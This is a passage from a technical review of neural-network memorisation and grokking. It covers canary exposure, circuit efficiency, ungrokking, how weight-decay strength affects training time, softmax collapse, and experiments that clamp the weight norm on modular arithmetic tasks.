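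### One secret in a language model

Regularisers that reduce the storage of many random labels may still leave individual items in place. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, tested this on a language model with about 600,000 parameters, trained on 5 megabytes of financial news. They inserted a random sequence, which they call a canary, such as a sentence containing a random nine-digit number. After training, they ranked all possible versions of the sentence by the probability that the model gave them. The measure of memorisation is

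exposure = log₂(number of possible versions) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A canary that ranks first among a billion versions has an exposure of about 30 bits, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1 bit.

The original model did not overfit, and neither weight decay nor dropout reduced its memorisation. Carlini and colleagues then trained on only 5% of the text to make the model overfit. An L2 penalty lowered the validation loss, so it was strong enough to affect training, but it did not change the canary's exposure. They also tried dropout rates from 0 to 90%, with ten models at each rate, and found no statistically significant reduction in memorisation. A small effect is still possible, but dropout clearly did not reliably prevent the model from memorising the canary.

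These results may differ from those of Arpit and colleagues because the amount of random data differs. When every label is random, the network has to memorise all of them. A single canary contains only 30 bits, which take up very little of the capacity of a model with 600,000 parameters, so a regulariser could reduce total capacity considerably without preventing the model from memorising the canary. This explanation is tentative because the architectures and measures also differ.

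In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, differentially private training prevented memorisation when general limits on the weights did not. It caps the gradient from each example and adds random noise, so no single example can change the weights much. The method cut exposure from 31 to 3.2 or less, even with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. The best private model had a test loss of 1.26, compared with 1.17 without the protection.

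### From storage to structure

Random-label tests can establish that a regulariser prevents or slows memorisation under given conditions. It is harder to use them to explain why a network learns compact structure on real data, because random labels have no compact rule to learn. A regulariser can only hinder the fit to random labels, but on real data it may also change the balance between memorising examples and learning a rule that covers them.

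Morris and colleagues found that their models began to memorise less and generalise more once a text dataset exceeded the models' capacity. They originally described this as the start of grokking, but the abstract of the conference version no longer uses the word. The change is sensible, because grokking is delayed generalisation within one training run, whereas they compared models trained on different amounts of data.

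If effective capacity determines the dataset size at which memorisation begins to fall, a regulariser that halves random-label capacity should also halve that size. Testing this would require regulariser sweeps on both random data and real text. Without those sweeps, a measurement of random-label capacity can't show whether weight decay or dropout makes generalisation begin at a smaller dataset size.

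A network can learn general patterns without filling its capacity to memorise. When Arpit and colleagues randomised some of the labels in CIFAR-10, validation accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set. The network learned the shared patterns first and memorised the random labels afterwards, although it had the capacity for both. Separating weight decay's effect on memorisation from its effect on learning a general rule requires a task that the same network can solve either way, such as modular addition. Some grokking experiments use random labels alongside modular addition to isolate the part of the network that memorises.

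## Grokking experiments that vary weight decay at fixed size

Training the same network on modular addition at several values of λ tests whether weight decay determines if the network memorises the training pairs or computes the sums. Varma, Shah and colleagues argued in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that the outcome depends on which solution produces the same outputs with a smaller weight norm. In their experiments, the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on which solution a network ended with. Other experiments show that weight decay strongly affects how long training takes, and that too much weight decay can prevent even memorisation.

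### Circuit efficiency

A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that turns an input into a score, or logit, for each possible answer. The network gives the answer with the highest logit. Varma and colleagues distinguish a memorising circuit, which is right only on the training examples, from a generalising circuit, which is right on new ones too. A network can contain both, and its logits are then the sum of theirs.

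Even after a circuit fits the training data, larger logits keep lowering the cross-entropy loss. But larger logits require larger weights, which weight decay penalizes, so training settles where the two effects balance. A circuit's efficiency is how large its logits are for a given weight norm. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network can lower its total loss by shifting norm from the less efficient circuit to the more efficient one.

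Grokking occurs if the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, because the network memorises first and the generalising circuit then grows and replaces the memorising one. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, where training adjusted only the strength of each. Test loss fell late, as in grokking. The generalising table never grew when they made it less efficient than the memorising one, and test loss fell without delay when both tables could grow equally fast.

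They also worked out how the best solution divides the output between circuits that give the same logits on the training data. Let wᵢ be the strength of circuit i and Pᵢ its norm at strength 1. If multiplying a circuit's weights by c multiplies its output by c^κ, strength wᵢ requires a norm of Pᵢwᵢ^(1/κ). Training then minimises

f(Σᵢwᵢ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Pᵢ² wᵢ^(2/κ)

The data loss f depends only on the total strength, so the penalty alone determines the division. For κ below 2, the best division is

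wᵢ ∝ Pᵢ^(−2κ/(2−κ))

The simulation used κ = 1.2 and a memorising table that needed twice the norm, so the generalising table should end up eight times as strong. For κ of 2 or more, the most efficient circuit produces the whole output. In both cases λ affects the total strength but not how it is divided between the circuits.

### The critical dataset size

Memorising takes more weight norm as the dataset grows, because a memorising circuit has to store nearly every new training example. A generalising circuit already gets new examples right, so it needs no extra norm. The memorising circuit's efficiency should therefore fall with each added example, while the generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. Memorising is probably more efficient for a handful of examples, and the critical dataset size is the point at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

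Suppose, for illustration, that logits of a certain size cost 2 units of squared norm per memorised example, or 1,800 units for a generalising circuit. With an L2 penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², the penalties are:

| Training examples | Memorising, λ = 0.0005 | Generalising, λ = 0.0005 | Memorising, λ = 0.001 | Generalising, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| 900 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
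| 3,600 | 1.8 | 0.45 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Memorising is cheaper below 900 examples and generalising is cheaper above. Doubling λ doubles every penalty and leaves the crossover at 900.

### Tests on addition modulo 113

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions on one-layer transformers with 512 hidden units, trained with AdamW. They isolated memorisation by training networks on random labels, and assumed that the entire final weight norm was used to memorise. They isolated generalisation by training on large datasets and keeping only the networks in which the trigonometric algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits.

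The experiments varied the dataset size, weight decay (λ) and random seed, then grouped the networks by the size of the correct logit. Within each group, the norm rose with the number of examples for memorising networks but stayed flat for generalising ones. Both findings match the prediction, but networks varied widely between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks were more efficient than some of the generalising ones. Random labels may also overstate the norm needed to memorise real sums, because a network can store a + b and b + a as one fact, while random labels usually give the two pairs different answers.

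The theory also predicts that a network which has generalised will return to memorising if its dataset shrinks below the critical size. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training them on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds at each of seven sizes. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. This differs from the forgetting that often occurs when networks train on new examples, because the subsets contained only pairs the networks had already trained on.

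Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits might both contribute to the output and produce intermediate test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks from random weights, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least 6 clearly ended in this state. Many others were in it temporarily, sometimes for millions of epochs. One network with 1,532 training pairs stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million epochs, then reached 100% as its weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that the network had learned a more efficient generalising circuit, and that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalised fully with more training.

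The critical size is less definite than the theory suggests. Starting from random weights, one network reached about 70% test accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples. Networks that had already generalised ended at the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples. In related runs on small datasets, networks that started from a generalising solution finished with lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so some of the random starts had not reached the best available solution. Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size an oversimplified concept, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

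### A price on norm instead of a storage budget

If weight decay set a fixed limit on how many examples a network could memorise, a larger λ would lower that limit, and the network would have to generalise once the dataset exceeded it. If doubling λ halved the limit, ungrokking would begin at half the dataset size, for example at 450 examples instead of 900. A plot of final test accuracy against dataset size would then show a separate curve for each λ, further to the left as λ rises.

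Varma and colleagues made this plot for ungrokked networks, and the curves for different values of λ almost coincided. They repeated the experiment on other modular operations and on combining permutations, and for most of these tasks the transition again did not depend on λ. This is consistent with λ acting as a penalty per unit of squared norm that is the same for both circuits, so that raising it increases both circuits' penalties without changing which is smaller.

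Ordinary grokking is also some evidence against the budget picture, though weaker evidence than ungrokking. At λ = 1, the addition network memorises its whole training set before it generalises, so it has room for the memorised examples at least for a while. But weight decay acts slowly, so the network might be able to hold the memorised solution only temporarily. In the ungrokking runs, the networks ended training with a memorised solution under steady decay.

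Even so, the crossover is unlikely to be exactly independent of λ. A larger λ makes the final logits smaller, and the crossover will move if the norms of the memorising and generalising circuits change differently with logit size. The theorem also assumes an L2 penalty, while the experiments used AdamW's decoupled decay.

Alternatively, implicit regularisation might determine the crossover, in which case λ would not matter either. Varma and colleagues accept that their efficiency account is incomplete, since grokking can occur without weight decay, and suggest that the optimiser, like weight decay, may favour efficient circuits. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) rejects the efficiency account because it found grokking with no decay and a rising weight norm.

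The ungrokking result also shows a weakness in regulariser sweeps that leave out λ = 0. A researcher who tried only positive values would see no change in final accuracy and might conclude that regularisation was irrelevant. If weight decay acts as a penalty, using it at all can determine final accuracy even though varying its strength does not.

### How the strength of weight decay affects training time

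In a model with three weights, changing λ can change the speed of learning with little effect on the result. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) trains the linear model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ to add three numbers, using the single example 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Any weights that sum to 3 fit the example. Training first reaches such a solution and then moves towards the one with the smallest norm, (1, 1, 1), which adds any three numbers correctly. If the loss is half the squared error and the penalty is (λ/2)‖θ‖², each weight ends at 3/(3 + λ). This is 0.99 at λ = 0.03, so any small λ leads to nearly the same weights. At λ = 3 each weight is 0.5, and the model no longer fits its training example.

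Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a similar result for general losses in the limit of small λ, if training without decay converges. Training first follows nearly the same path as it would without decay. After a time of order 1/λ, it drifts through the set of solutions it has reached, towards those with smaller norm.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* predicts that the time to generalise is proportional to 1/(αλ), where α is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. This held across a grid of networks with one hidden layer and a second grid of 1,890 small transformers. The paper notes that some linear models follow the same rule, so the timing does not show whether a network has learned new features.

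Sweeps on other transformers gave broadly similar results. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, trained 210 networks with about 820,000 parameters on addition modulo 97. Between λ = 0.1 and λ = 2, about 90 to 100% of the networks generalised, and the time to generalise fell about 13-fold as λ rose, from 1,090 to 83 epochs. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) reports that networks learning several operations at once took two to four times as long to generalise at λ = 0.1 as at 0.2 to 0.3.

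Almost none of Verma's networks generalised below λ ≈ 0.016. This threshold may reflect the length of training more than a change in the final solution. At λ = 0.016 and Verma's learning rate of 0.001, a weight with no gradient takes about 43,000 steps (more than 4,000 epochs) to halve. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) places the threshold near λ = 1, about 60 times higher, and reports that fewer than 60% of its configurations generalised at λ = 0.1. Because the threshold varies this much between set-ups, it is unlikely to be a property of the task.

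More training does not always help, either. When Verma continued 20 runs to 20,000 epochs, 4 of them lost the ability to generalise.

### Manir and Rupa's sweep

Manir and Rupa varied λ for two networks of width 512 on addition modulo 97, with 1,882 training pairs. One was a four-layer MLP trained by SGD with a learning rate of 0.03, and the other was a one-layer transformer trained by AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001. The delay in the table is the average number of steps between memorising and generalising.

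| Network | λ | Seeds that generalised | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | memorised only |
| MLP | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 |
| MLP | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,000 |
| MLP | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,000 |
| MLP | 0.002 | 0 of 3 | did not memorise |
| MLP | 0.005 | 0 of 3 | did not memorise |
| Transformer | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | did not generalise |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 203,000 |
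| Transformer | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,000 |
| Transformer | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,000 |
| Transformer | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 |

Manir and Rupa conclude that grokking occurs only in a narrow range of weight decay λ, which describes their MLP well. The MLP's grokking delay shrank almost in proportion to 1/λ up to λ = 0.001, but at λ = 0.002 the network did not memorise the training set within 60,000 steps. The transformer, however, generalised over a fiftyfold range of λ, and the sweep did not reach an upper limit.

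The best λ for the transformer is also uncertain. Manir and Rupa identified λ = 5 as best because its mean delay was 24,000 steps. But when they ran five seeds at λ = 5, the mean delay was 50,800 steps, the same as for five seeds at λ = 1.

They also describe the transformer as needing 5,000 times stronger weight decay than the MLP. Much of this difference comes from the optimisers. The decay per step, which is the learning rate times the weight decay (αλ), differs by a factor of about 170. The MLP's momentum of 0.9 amplifies a steady pull on the weights about tenfold, which reduces the factor to roughly 17.

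### When strong decay prevents memorisation

The MLP did not fail at λ = 0.002 for lack of parameters. Its training answers contain about 12,400 bits, roughly 0.01 bits for each of its 1.15 million parameters, and the same network memorised them easily at λ = 0.001.

A penalty on norm can also explain this failure. λ cancels when we compare two circuits, but not when we compare a circuit with learning nothing. A network that guesses evenly among 113 answers has a cross-entropy loss of ln 113, or about 4.73, so no circuit can lower the loss by more than that. In the earlier illustration with 3,600 examples, raising λ to 0.006 would bring the penalty to 5.4 for the generalising circuit and 21.6 for the memorising one. With logits of that size, learning nothing would give a lower total of loss and penalty than either circuit.

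*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* describes the failure more gradually, for networks with one hidden layer and a squared loss. Let y be the part of the target that lies along one useful direction, and let Λ measure how readily training can change the outputs in that direction. Soon after the initial fit, the network reproduces the fraction

Λ / (Λ + 2λ)

of y. The formula resembles the one for ridge regression, except that Λ can change. The remaining error increases Λ, weight decay reduces it, and it settles at

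−λ + √(λ² + ay)

where a is the strength of the first effect and λ is measured relative to the scale of the loss. If ay = 1, the network ends up reproducing 82% of y at λ = 0.1 but only 17% at λ = 1. Strong decay can therefore stop a network from generalising or from fitting its training data at all. The theory's boundaries between these outcomes matched the experiments fairly well, but only after the researchers had fitted the curves to the same results.

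Depth probably makes the MLP's failure more abrupt. Its output depends on a product of six weight matrices, so shrinking every weight by 10% reduces the output by nearly half. The transformer has LayerNorm before its attention and feedforward layers, which makes its output less sensitive to the size of some weights. This may be why it tolerated a wider range of λ, although the two networks also differed in depth and optimiser.

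The effect of weight decay also depends on the gradient. Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *NeuralGrok*, trained two-layer transformers on four operations modulo 97. With λ = 0.001 the networks learned all four, and with λ = 0.01 they neither memorised nor generalised. With a method that amplifies slowly changing gradients, however, λ = 0.01 made the network generalise faster on addition. A storage limit set by λ alone would have prevented learning with both methods, so the failure in standard training is better explained by a gradient too weak to counter the decay.

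In very small networks, a tenfold change in weight decay can determine whether most networks generalise or none do. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with 12,000 parameters on addition modulo 10. The share that generalised was 27% at λ = 0.01, 90% at λ = 0.1 and zero at λ = 1.

### Weight norm at the moment of generalisation

Some researchers propose that a network generalises when its weight norm falls to a critical value. If so, λ would matter mainly because it determines how soon the norm reaches that value. Manir and Rupa found some support for this. They measured the root-mean-square weight, which is the norm divided by the square root of the number of parameters. Two of their MLPs, one with GELU units and one with ReLU, generalised at almost the same value, about 0.022, although the ReLU network took seven times as long.

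The critical value depends on λ, though. In Manir and Rupa's transformer, it fell from 0.0254 at λ = 1 to 0.0160 at λ = 5, with one seed each. Truong and colleagues found the same trend in the total norm, which was about 63 at λ = 0.3, 55 at λ = 1 and 49 at λ = 3. At λ = 3, changing the learning rate tenfold changed the time to generalise sevenfold but barely changed the norm at which the network generalised. The norm may therefore partly reflect the level at which decay and gradients balance, rather than a fixed amount that the generalising solution requires.

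### Compressed size during grokking

Norm is also an incomplete measure of how much a network has stored. If a weight can take values up to a maximum size r in steps of δ, it holds about log₂(r/δ) bits. Halving r removes only one bit per weight, so a network with small weights can still store information in their precise values.

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured complexity by compressing the network itself. Simply compressing the file of weights does not work well, because most of its content is noise left over from the random starting weights and from training. DeMoss and colleagues therefore simplify the network first:

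1. They keep only the largest singular values of each weight matrix, up to a chosen share of the total. They use this form only if it needs fewer numbers than the original matrix, which for a 128-by-512 matrix means a rank of at most 102.
2. They round the remaining numbers to a grid with a chosen spacing.
3. They check that the training loss has changed by less than a tolerance ε, and discard the attempt if it has not.
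4. They compress the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, and record the file size.

An automatic search over the share and the spacing finds the smallest file. The size of that file is an approximate upper bound on the network's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs it). The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from compressing the weights directly.

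DeMoss and colleagues applied the measure to one- and two-layer transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. In networks trained with weight decay of λ = 1, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the networks generalised. Without regularisation, complexity rose and mostly stayed high, and the networks did not generalise in the time allowed. Effective rank also fell in the regularised networks but stayed close to its maximum in the unregularised ones.

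All the networks for a given task had the same number of parameters, so the fall in complexity was a change in effective capacity at constant nominal capacity. The peak also shows that the regularised network could hold a more complex solution than the one it ended with. This again suggests that weight decay penalised the complex solution without making the network unable to store it.

DeMoss and colleagues trained a third group of networks with weight decay, a penalty on effective rank, and random noise added to the weights, which prevents a network from storing information in very small weight differences. These networks compressed further than those trained with weight decay alone, which supports the point about fine detail.

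One weakness of the measure is that a large file may mean only that the search failed to find a pattern. When DeMoss and colleagues used rounding without the low-rank step, the measure no longer rose and fell for addition and subtraction in the networks with weight decay alone. The main results also use a generous tolerance of ε = 1, which could lower the typical probability of the correct answer from nearly 100% to about 37%, although the pattern was similar at other tolerances.

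The comparison between regularised and unregularised networks has two limitations. On subtraction and division, training without regularisation collapsed during memorisation, so those two tasks provide little evidence about whether a stable unregularised network would have stayed complex. Weight decay was either off or at λ = 1, so the comparison does not show whether the final compressed size depends on λ or, like test accuracy after ungrokking, hardly changes with it.

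## Grokking experiments that remove weight decay or fix the weight norm

Changing λ alters both how strongly the weights are shrunk and the norm at which they settle, so sweeping over λ cannot separate the two effects. Experiments that remove weight decay or hold the norm at a chosen value suggest that generalisation requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm. In networks without normalisation layers, however, the norm strongly affects how long generalisation takes.

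### Generalisation with a rising norm

*When Data Falls Short* presents evidence against the efficiency account from distillation, in which a student network learns partly by matching a trained teacher's output probabilities. The teacher was a one-layer transformer that had generalised on arithmetic modulo 113, and the student learned the same operation modulo 107. With 20% of the pairs and no weight decay, the student generalised while its weight norm kept rising. Networks trained on the same amount of data without a teacher had not generalised after 30,000 steps, with or without weight decay.

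Weight decay was therefore unnecessary when a teacher guided the network, but it still mattered for networks trained without one. When trained alone on 30% of the pairs, a network with weight decay generalised, while one without it had not after 15,000 steps.

The rising norm is also weaker evidence against the efficiency account than it seems. Without weight decay, the logits can keep growing, so the norm can rise even as the network shifts to a more efficient circuit. A direct test would compare the norms of memorising and generalising networks whose logits are the same size.

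Varma and colleagues suggest that implicit regularisation adds to the effect of weight decay, and that their sum determines how fast the generalising circuit takes over. For example, if implicit regularisation acted like extra weight decay of strength λ₀, the time to generalise with weight decay λ would be roughly proportional to 1/(λ + λ₀), which is long but finite at λ = 0.

This idea has some theoretical support. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the outputs by a fixed power of c. Earlier proofs show that once such a network classifies its training data correctly, gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss keeps increasing the correct logit's lead over the other logits, relative to the weight norm. This is close to a preference for efficient circuits. However, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, without the rounding that occurs on computers.

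### Softmax collapse

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, argue that rounding often explains why networks fail to generalise without weight decay. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, and the probability of the correct answer y is

p_y = exp(z_y) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the correct logit is p_y − 1.

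Prieto and colleagues use the term "naïve loss minimisation" for lowering this loss after memorisation by scaling up the logits, without changing the network's answers. In a homogeneous network, scaling up the weights also scales up the logits. After memorisation, the updates in their networks aligned with the weights, most strongly in the output layer, where the cosine similarity reached 0.9 (1 means the same direction).

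The growing logits eventually cause a rounding error. A 32-bit floating-point number keeps 24 significant binary digits, so adding less than about one ten-millionth to 1 leaves it at 1. When the correct logit leads the others by roughly 16, their exponentials are too small to change the softmax sum. The computed probability is then exactly 1, and the loss and the correct logit's gradient are both zero, so the example no longer pushes that logit up. Wrong logits can still receive small gradients. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse.

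Higher precision only delays collapse. By the same calculation, it begins at a lead of about 7 with 16-bit numbers and about 36 with 64-bit numbers.

To test the explanation, Prieto and colleagues trained an MLP with two hidden layers of 200 units on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. Test accuracy stopped improving when collapse began. Collapse began sooner with 32-bit than with 64-bit numbers, and sooner on smaller datasets. When trained on 40% of the pairs, the network did not generalise even in 64-bit precision. As a check, they set the gradients for the correct answers to zero by hand, which stopped generalisation in much the same way.

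They then replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows much more slowly:

s(x) = x + 1 if x ≥ 0, and 1/(1 − x) if x < 0

With this replacement, called StableMax, the MLP generalised on 40% of the pairs without weight decay, while its norm rose substantially. Neither explicit weight decay nor a falling norm is therefore necessary for grokking. This evidence is cleaner than the distillation result because there was no teacher.

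StableMax changes the loss as well as the rounding, since larger logits lower the loss much more slowly than with softmax. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that with StableMax, the correct logit's lead grew to about 10,000 and test accuracy was lower than with a corrected version of ordinary cross-entropy.

The choice of loss also helps to reconcile earlier results. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) points out that many demonstrations of grokking without regularisation use squared error, which penalises logits that are too large, so a network gains nothing by scaling up its outputs indefinitely. But Prieto and colleagues found that networks with more than one hidden layer did not generalise in the same squared-error settings.

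### Removing the part of the gradient that scales the weights

Prieto and colleagues also prevented the scaling directly. Their method, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that points along the weights θ:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / ‖θ‖²) θ

The update uses only g⊥, the component of the gradient perpendicular to the weights. With this change, a transformer trained by plain gradient descent without weight decay on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no long memorisation phase.

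In their view, weight decay mainly prevents rounding errors and the runaway growth in logits that causes them. This would also explain why networks trained with weight decay generalise late, because updates in other directions dominate only once the penalty balances the gain from larger logits.

However, ⊥Grad also limits the norm. A small step perpendicular to the weight vector barely lengthens it, so under plain gradient descent the norm stays close to its starting value. The experiment shows that a network can generalise quickly without explicit decay, but not that it would do so with an unrestricted norm. StableMax provides better evidence about the unrestricted case.

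Limiting activations can also speed up grokking. Yıldırım (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, forced a transformer's internal activations onto a sphere. On addition modulo 113, the network generalised after 820 epochs on average without weight decay, and weight decay with λ = 1 slowed this to 2,400. Networks with ordinary normalisation layers took more than 50,000 epochs. The cause of the speed-up is uncertain, because *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) notes that one version of this design also changes the readout, the logit scale and the initial weights.

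Another experiment by Prieto and colleagues comes closer to testing a shortage of parameters. They usually represented each number with 113 inputs, only one of which was switched on. When they used 14 random binary digits per number instead, training and test accuracy rose together without any regulariser. They attribute this to the data being harder to memorise. The change also shrinks the network's first layer, from 226 inputs to 28 for a pair of numbers. Because the representation of the data changed at the same time, we can't tell whether having fewer weights made the difference.

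### Penalties that favour sparse or low-rank weights

If weight decay matters because it favours a certain kind of solution, a different penalty might have the same effect. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) tested two alternatives in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*. The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. The nuclear-norm penalty favours matrices of low rank.

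An MLP trained on addition modulo 97 generalised late with either penalty, as it did with L2. With L1, the ordinary weight norm rose even as the network generalised. Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, training with a weak penalty of strength β first fits the data and then reduces the penalty over a time proportional to 1/(αβ). The inverse relationship between delay and regularisation strength therefore extends beyond weight decay to other penalties.

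A low weight norm is not sufficient for generalisation either. Suppose the true rule is y = x₂, and the only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and y = 2. A linear model fits this example with any weights that satisfy w₁ + 2w₂ = 2.

| Solution | w₁ | w₂ | Weight norm | Sum of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weight norm | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.2 |
| Smallest absolute sum | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

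The second solution is the true rule but has a larger weight norm. A weak L2 penalty leads to the first solution, which is wrong on most other inputs.

Notsawo and colleagues studied a larger version of this problem, with 30 measurements and 100 unknown weights, only five of which were nonzero. A weak L1 penalty recovered the true weights long after the model had fitted the measurements. An L2 penalty alone could not recover them. When training started from large weights, L2 produced a sudden late drop in test error that looked like grokking, but the model ended with the wrong solution.

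Extra parameters can replace the L1 penalty. When Notsawo and colleagues wrote each weight as a product of two or more trainable numbers, starting from small values, gradient descent found the sparse solution without an explicit penalty. The model was still linear, so the extra parameters changed which solution gradient descent found without adding any new functions. In a comparison at λ = 0, the original model would look short of parameters because adding more improves the result, but the improvement comes from implicit regularisation.

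### Sparse subnetworks with matched norms

In *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) asked whether the arrangement of a network's connections matters more than its norm. They trained an MLP with weight decay on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, then removed the 60% of weights with the smallest absolute values. They reset the remaining weights to their original random values and retrained this smaller network. It generalised almost as soon as it had memorised the training pairs, whereas the full network took much longer.

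The smaller network differs from the full one in three ways: it starts with a lower norm, it has fewer weights, and it keeps a particular set of connections. Minegishi and colleagues tested the first two separately. To test the effect of the norm, they scaled down the initial weights of a full network to match the smaller network's norm, but the scaled network still generalised much later than the smaller one. To test the effect of the number of weights, they removed the same share of weights before training, either at random or with one of three established pruning methods. These networks did no better than the full one.

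The second control shows that a shortage of parameters was not enough for fast generalisation, since the other pruned networks did not generalise quickly. The choice of connections mattered. That choice came from a network that had already generalised, so it carried information about the solution. Connections chosen before the original network had generalised did not lead to full generalisation.

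The norm control is less convincing, because Minegishi and colleagues matched the norms only at the start. After that, weight decay and the gradients brought all the networks to similar norms. The experiment shows that a low starting norm is not enough for fast generalisation, but it does not test the effect of keeping the norm low.

They also started from a memorising network and froze its weights, so training determined only which ones to remove. Test accuracy rose to 92% on average after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% for ordinary training with weight decay from the same starting point. A memorising network can therefore contain much of a general solution. But removing weights also lowers the norm, so this experiment does not fully separate the effect of structure from the effect of the norm.

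### Moving along the zero-loss surface

A theory of ordinary training with weight decay helps explain why the weight norm and generalisation are so often linked. After memorisation, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, and together they form a surface of zero loss. *The Geometry of Grokking* proves that near this surface the loss gradient becomes perpendicular to it. The gradient therefore keeps the weights close to the surface, while weight decay moves them along it in the direction that reduces the norm fastest.

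A two-weight version of the previous section's addition model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows the path training takes. The only training example is 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add to 2 fit it, so the zero-loss surface is a straight line. Starting from (−1, 1), training reaches about (0, 2) within ten steps. The model then outputs 2x₂, which is correct for the training example but wrong whenever x₁ and x₂ differ. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves the weights along the line to about (1, 1), the point on the line with the smallest norm, where the model adds any two numbers correctly.

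The proof assumes squared-error loss, infinitely small steps and vanishingly weak weight decay. In small networks trained on modular addition, the actual updates matched the predicted direction most closely during the late rise in test performance.

Holding the norm at 2 in the two-weight model would stop this process, because only (0, 2) and (2, 0) fit the example at that norm and neither is the correct rule. A classifier trained with cross-entropy, however, could generalise at many norms, because scaling up a correct solution makes it more confident without changing its answers. Training would still have to find the right direction for the weights.

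In the first such experiments, Truong, Truong and colleagues (*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, 2026) froze the weight norm or removed weight decay as soon as a network had memorised its training data. None of the six altered runs generalised, while all three ordinary runs did. They concluded that the norm has to shrink to a threshold before the network can generalise.

If so, the length of the delay depends on how far the norm has to fall. Let V be the squared norm at memorisation and V\* its value at the threshold. Their formula is

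delay ≈ log(V/V\*) / (2καλ)

The factor κ corrects for AdamW, which shrank the norm of the one-layer transformers at about a quarter of the rate expected from decay alone (κ ≈ 0.24). If the norm has to halve, V/V\* is 4, and the delay at α = 0.001 and λ = 1 is about 2,900 steps. Calibrated on one setting, the formula predicted the delays of 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%. The formula describes training in which the norm can fall, and it does not show that networks cannot generalise at a higher norm.

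### Clamping the norm

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, by an overlapping team, tested this more directly. Truong and colleagues trained an MLP with about 88,000 weights, 256 hidden GELU units and no normalisation layers on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 59. They used AdamW with weight decay λ = 1. In ordinary training, the network generalised when its weight norm had fallen to about 54.6, called the natural norm here.

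In the main experiment, a clamp multiplied all the weights by a common factor at every step after memorisation to keep the total norm at a chosen value. The gradient could still change the direction of the weights and shift norm between layers. Each setting used 16 seeds, with matching initial weights and training pairs across settings. The table gives the median number of steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

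| Norm relative to natural | Norm held | Steps at α = 0.001 | Steps at α = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The networks generalised at every norm in the table, so the natural norm is not a threshold they must reach. But the norm had a large effect on timing. With ρ for the norm relative to its natural value, the first three rows at α = 0.001 fit

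time ∝ e^(7.4ρ)

Raising the norm by 15% of its natural value therefore roughly triples the time. A finer sweep gave a similar exponent, 7.64, for ρ from 0.85 to 1.25.

The clamp also removes almost all the effect of weight decay, because decay multiplies all the clamped weights by the same factor and the clamp immediately restores the norm. Generalisation under the clamp therefore did not depend on continued decay, which is consistent with the results of Prieto and colleagues. In this network, decay seems to speed up generalisation mainly by lowering the norm.

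The effective learning rate is lower at higher norms, because each step turns a longer weight vector by a smaller angle, but this effect is too small to explain the delay. Generalisation took 19 times as long at the highest norm in the table as at the lowest, a 1.5-fold difference in norm. Changing the learning rate eightfold changed the time to generalise by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

When the clamp held the norm at its natural value, the networks took about as long as in ordinary training. This suggests that clamping at every step does not by itself cause a delay.

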